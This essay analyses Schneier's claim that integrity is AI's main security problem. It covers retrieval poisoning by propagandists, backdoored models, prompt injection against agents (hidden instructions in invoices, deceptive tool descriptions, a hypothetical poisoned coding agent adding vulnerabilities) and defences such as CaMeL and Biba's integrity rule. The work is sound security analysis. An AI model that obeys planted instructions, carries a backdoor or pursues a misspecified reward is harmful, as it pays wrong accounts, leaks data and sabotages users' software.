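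In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain wrote a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the claim. Nobody trains and releases a new model in a day, so the claim came from retrieval rather than training. The stunt took Germain about 20 minutes, which suggests that anyone with something to sell has time to try it.

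Studies of the Russian material also mostly concern retrieval. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, repeatedly tested four chatbots from two countries with 13 prompts based on Kremlin disinformation. Of the 416 answers, 5 percent supported a false claim and 8 percent cited a Pravda site, in most cases with a caution. Almost all the citations came in answers to obscure questions that reputable outlets had not covered. The paper therefore attributes the citations to "data voids", or gaps in credible information, and finds little evidence of manipulation. It also criticizes NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for including in its count some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

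The 5 percent figure is a useful corrective, but data voids and manipulation are compatible explanations. A propagandist may choose a subject because nobody else covers it. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes the suspected Russian tactic as targeting data voids. Counting citations also cannot reveal what a model learned in training.

Later figures are higher where researchers deliberately sought gaps in coverage. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets ignore. Both models repeated contested or false claims in about 70 percent of their answers. Among those answers, Mistral presented the claim as true in 48 percent and Claude in 28 percent. According to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), the think tank Demos analyzed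 3,000 answers from five models about claims by one sanctioned Russian outlet and found that about one in six supported or amplified them. Ordinary users would see lower rates because they rarely ask such questions.

There is better evidence of Russian intentions. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) reports that Bloomberg obtained 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The documents include a plan for some 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, and the wider project was meant to influence both search engines and the data that chatbots learn from. This supports premise 1 because it shows an organization putting real effort into changing what AI systems tell people.

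Schneier was right that Russian operators are trying to change models through their training, but none of these studies shows that they have succeeded. They could have. *TildeOpen LLM* reports that its developers removed the Pravda sites from their data and knew of no earlier model whose developers had filtered propaganda in this way. The 250-document result doesn't establish that millions of articles must have had an effect, because a backdoor's trigger is a rare phrase that occurs nowhere else in the data, whereas a false claim about the war in Ukraine competes with a great deal of accurate reporting. A false claim has less competition on a subject that only the propagandist covers.

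Planting false pages for a chatbot to retrieve still counts as an integrity attack in NIST's taxonomy, so the distinction doesn't weaken premise 2. It does affect the remedy, because a search provider can drop a bad site the same day, while a developer may have to retrain a poisoned model. Dropping sites may not be enough, though. When GDI had Claude exclude 191 sites, they almost vanished from its search results, but the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other, out of 34).

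### Which failures do more harm

One argument for putting confidentiality first is that a leak can't be undone. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can fine-tune away its refusals and study its internals to design attacks on the original. The owner can fix the original but not the stolen copy. If a model is corrupted, by contrast, the owner can restore an earlier version, as long as somebody notices the corruption and a clean version exists.

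A rival may not need a model's weights to copy its abilities. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Distillation does not alter the stronger model, so even perfect integrity would not prevent it.

Many attackers of agents also seem to be after confidential data. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* opens with a list of recent incidents in which attackers got into private code repositories, e-mail, chat records and bank accounts. The list gives examples rather than a count, but it fits poorly with Schneier's view that adversaries eavesdrop only when they cannot manipulate.

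Misuse by people with legitimate access is a different kind of candidate for AI's central security problem. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* notes that malicious actors routinely use chatbots to adapt malware, find vulnerabilities and write phishing messages, and suggests that this may do more damage than Kremlin manipulation. If a chatbot helps with such a request because its safeguards miss it, the criminal has not tampered with anything. Better integrity, in the sense of correct and reliable output, would make the chatbot more useful to the criminal. Schneier's own DEF CON ranking also puts attacks that use AI above attacks on AI.

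One reply is that integrity gets less attention. Banerjee and Aarne argue that the market takes care of availability, because outages cost companies revenue, and that work on protecting model weights has begun to address confidentiality, while integrity has no comparable framework. If they are right, an extra researcher or dollar may well do more good on integrity than elsewhere. Integrity would then be the most neglected problem, but another problem could still be bigger.

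The stronger reply is that integrity failures spread. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence poisoning a coding agent in 2028 so that it adds subtle vulnerabilities to American software. Millions of engineers use the agent for nine months before anyone finds out, and by then nobody can tell the safe code from the rest. Stealing a model, by contrast, does not corrupt the work of people who keep using the original. The scenario is not evidence, though the backdoor experiments make its first step more credible. Still, the spies in the scenario gain access to financial and military systems, which they could use to steal secrets as easily as to commit sabotage.

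Whether integrity ranks first probably depends on what a system is allowed to read and do. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* ties the severity of an attack to an agent's access to sensitive data and its ability to act. The worst likely outcome is a leak for an assistant that can search a hospital's psychiatric records but can't change anything, and a wrong dose for one that controls an infusion pump.

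## Whether AI systems can be built with integrity

Premise 4 of Schneier's argument is that today's systems cannot reliably tell data from commands, and that engineers lack ways to measure or restore integrity. The first problem arises because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request, and the text of any web page or e-mail it has fetched as one sequence of tokens. Nothing in a token records who wrote it or what authority the writer has. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to prioritize instructions in some parts over others, but training only makes the right behavior likely. Prompt injection works when an attacker finds wording that gets the model to follow the wrong part.

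Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats a customer's name as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. In an October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Raghavan reject the obvious substitutes. They argue that attackers can copy the markers developers put around outside text, that attackers can claim authority if models rank instructions by it, and that using separate models gives attackers more to attack. Their objection to markers is too quick, because a program can strip exact copies of the markers out of a web page before the model sees it. But the page can still contain a sentence that reads like something the user would write, and the model can then judge that sentence only by its wording.

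### The four steps of an agent's loop

Schneier and Raghavan organize the dangers to AI agents around the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised to describe how fighter pilots make decisions. An agent goes through the same steps repeatedly. Suppose one pays a small company's bills:

- Observe: The agent reads an invoice. The sender can hide an instruction in it, or doctor a scanned image so that the agent misreads it.
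- Orient: The agent interprets the invoice using its training and whatever is already in its context. Poisoned training data may have left a backdoor, and an earlier message may have falsely announced that a supplier has changed banks.
- Decide: The agent chooses what to do. Someone who fine-tuned the model may have changed how it chooses. This step can also fail without an attacker, if the developer accidentally rewarded the model for clearing invoices rather than for paying the right ones.
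- Act: The agent calls a payment tool, which it knows only from a written description. Schneier and Raghavan warn that "Submit SQL query" might really mean copying out the whole database.

Because each pass through the loop feeds the next, corruption can last. If the agent summarizes a long conversation to save space, the summary may include the planted instruction. Wiping the agent's memory removes the instruction, but also everything the agent needs for the job. Boyd's pilots tried to go through the loop faster than their opponents, but when an opponent supplies what the agent observes, going faster only leaves less time to check it.

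Schneier and Raghavan conclude that agents face a trilemma: "Fast, smart, secure; pick any two." A fast and smart agent has no time to verify its inputs. A smart and secure one checks everything slowly, because AI can't do the checking. A fast and secure one has deliberately limited abilities. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 article on Schneier on Security, gives an example of the last kind, a drive-through system that can process only food orders and refers everything else to a manager.

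The trilemma is an unproven rule of thumb. The October essay supports it with little more than those three cases, and the January article says only that we "probably" face it. The second case is the most doubtful. Ordinary, non-AI software can check in milliseconds whether a payee is on an approved list. If enough of an agent's important actions allow checks like that, the agent can be secure without being slow, though it may be less useful.

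### Why a low failure rate may not be enough

The January article also points out that developers train models for the average case, while security depends on the outliers. If an agent resists 99 percent of attacks and the attacks are independent, the probability that at least one of 500 succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3 percent. An attacker who can send e-mail for free can easily make 500 attacks.

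Repeated attacks on a model are not independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on the first attempt, 33.6 percent within ten attempts and 63 percent within 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would have been about 38 percent within ten and 99 percent within 100. They were lower probably because some situations are easy to attack and others hard, and repeating an attack in a hard one gains little. But the same correlation helps an attacker who has many targets, because an e-mail that hijacks one agent will probably hijack many others that run the same model.

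Newer models do much better on the same kind of test. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, reports results on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with AI developers and British and American government institutes. The benchmark has 1,804 attacks from public competitions, across 37 scenarios. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1 percent of cases on the first attempt and 1.0 percent within 15 attempts. Among other companies' models, the lowest rate within 15 attempts was 9.2 percent, and most were between 24 and 53 percent.

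Those attacks were fixed in advance, however. Anthropic also reports tests in which an automated attacker from Gray Swan had practiced on the same scenarios it was tested on, with 200 attempts at each. In the browser test, human experts had developed the attacks against an older model, and each scenario allowed ten attempts. The safeguards in the table are filters that inspect what the model reads and, in the browser test, also block dangerous actions.

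| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Safeguards | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | Off | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding, earlier attacker | On | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Off | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | On | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | Off | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Operating a computer | On | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
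| Browsing | Off | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
| Browsing | On | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The coding results reflect a filter that was meant to prevent misuse but made the system easier to hijack. When the filter judged that a request might involve hacking, it passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. With the safeguards off, every success by the stronger attacker came through that model, while Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself without a failure. Anthropic calls the test highly permissive, since real attackers don't usually know their target's setup and risk detection if they keep trying. That is fair, but anyone can buy access to a popular coding agent and practice on it.

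The zero for browsing is encouraging, as was an earlier zero for Opus 5, which The Decoder covered under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. It is not a guarantee, because even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of what users encounter, the true failure rate could be as high as 2.7 percent of scenarios, at 95 percent confidence. OpenAI's figures from August 2026 are of the same order as the better Claude results. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates of 2.94 to 3.77 percent for instructions hidden in material that the three GPT-5.6 models read. OpenAI describes its later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust.

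An attack success rate of one in a thousand may be tolerable for an agent whose actions people can see and undo. But Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues (2026) note that users tend to see only an agent's final response, so they may not learn what it did before responding. For payments, it would be better to have a rule that holds however persuasive the attacker's text is.

### Separating content from command

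Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation published such a rule in 1977, before the web existed. The 1987 workshop on Clark and Wilson's model had his formal integrity policy to draw on. One version of the policy, the low-water-mark rule, gives every program and piece of data an integrity level. A program that reads something below its own level drops to that level, and it can never change anything above its current level.

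Suppose a user's instructions and the payment system are at level 2, and e-mail from strangers is at level 0. An assistant starts at level 2 because it has read only its user's instructions. When it opens a stranger's e-mail, it drops to min(2, 0) = 0. If it then tries to make a payment, the system refuses because 0 is below 2. The rule doesn't depend on judging whether the e-mail contained an attack, so clever wording doesn't help the attacker.

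The rule also stops the assistant from paying a genuine invoice from a stranger, such as a plumber. An assistant that reads e-mail all day drops to level 0 with the first message and stays there until someone restarts it. The user could approve each payment, but people who have to approve everything soon stop reading the requests.

CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, avoids much of this drawback by dividing the assistant in two. If the user asks it to pay the plumber's latest invoice, one model receives only that request and writes a short program to find the newest e-mail from the plumber, extract the amount and the account number, and pay. A second model, which has no tools, reads the e-mail and fills in the two values. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the payment against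 a policy. An instruction hidden in the e-mail cannot add a step, because the first model wrote the program before the second read the e-mail. It can still change the account number, so the policy must catch that, for example by allowing payments only to accounts the user has approved.

This answers Schneier and Raghavan's complaint that separate models give attackers more to attack. An attacker who takes over the second model can supply a missing value but can't choose the action. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, identify reduced usefulness, rather than the speed of the checks, as the main drawback, because an agent that plans without seeing outside content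 does badly when the plan should depend on that content. For example, a user might reasonably ask an agent to "do whatever my accountant's e-mail asks," but nobody can write the program for that request before reading the e-mail.

Later designs make different compromises. Fides, from Microsoft, also separates trusted instructions from untrusted data and tracks how information flows between tools. Progent lets developers write rules about which tool calls an agent may make, so its protection is only as good as the rules. DRIFT makes a plan from the user's request and uses a language model to evaluate any departures from it. This is more flexible, but Qu and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to fool that model.

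### What separation does not cover

Qu and colleagues propose a standard for judging all these defenses. They compare an agent to a compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions and must preserve its meaning. An agent likewise translates a user's intent into actions, and it has "intent-to-execution integrity" if four properties hold:

- Instruction integrity: every action traces back to an instruction from the authenticated user.
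- Data flow integrity: data reaches only the destinations it is allowed to reach.
- Tool integrity: tools do what they declare and nothing else.
- Judgment integrity: irrelevant material planted in the data does not change the agent's decisions.

The second property is largely about confidentiality, since its main purpose is to stop an agent from sending out passwords and private records. Qu and colleagues assessed 11 defenses and found that none fully covers all four properties. They credit CaMeL with fully enforcing the first two, but it assumes that tools are trustworthy and does not protect judgment. Trusting tools is risky for agents such as OpenClaw, whose users install add-ons written by strangers. Qu and colleagues cite an audit that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1 percent of 42,447 add-ons.

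Judgment integrity is the hardest to achieve. Qu and colleagues write it as J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d), where q is the user's request, d is the material the agent must read, δ is a planted addition that doesn't change the right answer, and J is the agent's decision. If an agent reviews a scientific paper, for example, a sentence claiming that leading experts admire the paper should not affect the review. Separation can't enforce this, because the agent has to read the paper to judge it.

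The formula also doesn't make clear how to treat convincing lies. Suppose someone adds forged test results to a product page. If the "right answer" depends on how good the product really is, the forgery doesn't change it, and the agent must ignore evidence that would deceive a careful human, which is a standard no reader could meet. If the right answer depends on what a sound reasoner would conclude from the page, the forgery does change it, so the property doesn't protect against false content, even though Schneier's broad sense of integrity covers such content.

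Another gap is that the model itself may be poisoned. Qu and colleagues omit this possibility by tracing every threat to untrusted data or untrusted tools. In backdoor experiments by Hu and colleagues, a file path was enough to make an agent issue a malicious command. If CaMeL's planning model had such a backdoor and a user mentioned the path, the model could write the command into the program without reading anything from outside. Only a policy that happened to forbid the command would stop it.

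### Signatures, provenance and attestation

Schneier's other technical remedies concern proof of origin. A digital signature shows that the holder of a certain key signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. A provenance record lists where data came from and what people or programs did to it. Both help with recovery, because a developer who discovers a poisoned batch of data can find out which models used it. Neither shows that the content is true. A signed reading from a thermometer beside a heater is authentic but useless as a measure of the weather. In the SolarWinds attack, the malicious update carried the company's valid signature because the hackers inserted their code before the company signed the update.

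Remote attestation proves to a remote user which code a computer is running. Special hardware isolates a program even from the computer's operator, measures its code, and sends the user cryptographic evidence of the result. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), this protects against a threat that software defenses can't handle, a cloud operator who secretly alters an agent or its tools' output. But it covers only what runs inside that hardware, which usually excludes an agent's outside tools and data sources. Forough and colleagues found no established framework that covers an agent from end to end. Attestation also can't detect a backdoor that was already in a model when it was installed, because it only confirms that the model is running as installed.

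### Schneier's conflicting answers

Schneier has given several answers to whether AI systems can be built with integrity. In his April 2025 talk, he asked whether people can build an integrous system out of non-integrous parts, and said that the answer "isn't obviously yes, but it isn't obviously no, either". In August he and Ottenheimer were more confident. They wrote in their *Spectrum* essay that the tools for building systems with integrity "already exist" and that what is missing is a change of mind-set. In October he and Raghavan asked whether the architecture of AI "permits integrity at all". The January 2026 article calls prompt injection "an unsolvable problem" but says one paragraph later that "we honestly don't know" whether anyone can build a language model that is immune to it.

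The statements conflict less if they are about different things. Signatures, access controls and backups already protect data that a system stores or sends, but no comparable tool verifies how a model interprets what it reads, which is the subject of the October essay. However, the August essay makes its claim about AI systems as a whole, and a few paragraphs earlier it calls for sustained research into verifying integrity and recovering from breaches. That research would hardly be necessary if only the mind-set were missing.

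"Unsolvable" is also too strong for what the January article shows. Even if it is difficult to make a model immune, engineers can still build a system that limits what a hijacked model can do, as CaMeL does. Schneier seems to accept this, because SC World reports that in March 2026 he recommended a hard separation between content and command. Premise 4 is therefore right about models but overstated about systems. Engineers can protect an agent's choice of actions, though this makes the agent somewhat less useful, and they have no comparable method for protecting its judgment.

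### Rules for companies, public models and Solid

Schneier doesn't expect technology to be enough, since companies have little reason to pay for security that mainly benefits other people. In the April 2025 talk he called for laws that require transparency about how companies train and use AI, set minimum security standards, and impose penalties large enough to change behavior. He argued that governments make a mistake when they regulate "the AIs and not the humans behind them". This criticism is unfair to the European Union's AI Act, which he mentioned in that passage, because the Act's duties fall on the companies that provide and deploy AI systems. A law can't make a model immune to prompt injection, but it could require separation and logs for agents that handle money, or make companies pay for the losses their agents cause.

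Schneier also wants public AI models, built by universities, nonprofit groups or governments, that individuals could run. Their builders would answer to the public rather than to shareholders, which addresses his worry about double agents. But the models would be just as open to prompt injection as commercial ones. He adds that some should be trained on private or even secret data, such as everyone's medical records. Outsiders could not check that data for poisoning, so the public would have to rely on auditors with special access.

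Schneier's most concrete proposal is the "active wallet", an AI assistant built on Solid. A person's e-mail, fitness data and card transactions would sit in one store under that person's control, and apps would need permission to read or change them. This could help with input integrity, since people are well placed to notice errors in their own records. Ottenheimer also works for Inrupt, so he shares Schneier's commercial interest in Solid. Inrupt's *Data Integrity* (2025) lists him as the company's vice president of trust and digital ethics, and promotes wallets built on Solid. It also said that the tools for strong integrity controls "already exist" four months before the two men wrote the same in *Spectrum*. The claim could still be true, but a wallet doesn't solve the problem Schneier and Raghavan describe. The assistant would still have to read text from strangers, and a successful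 prompt injection could reach everything in the store that the assistant has permission to use.
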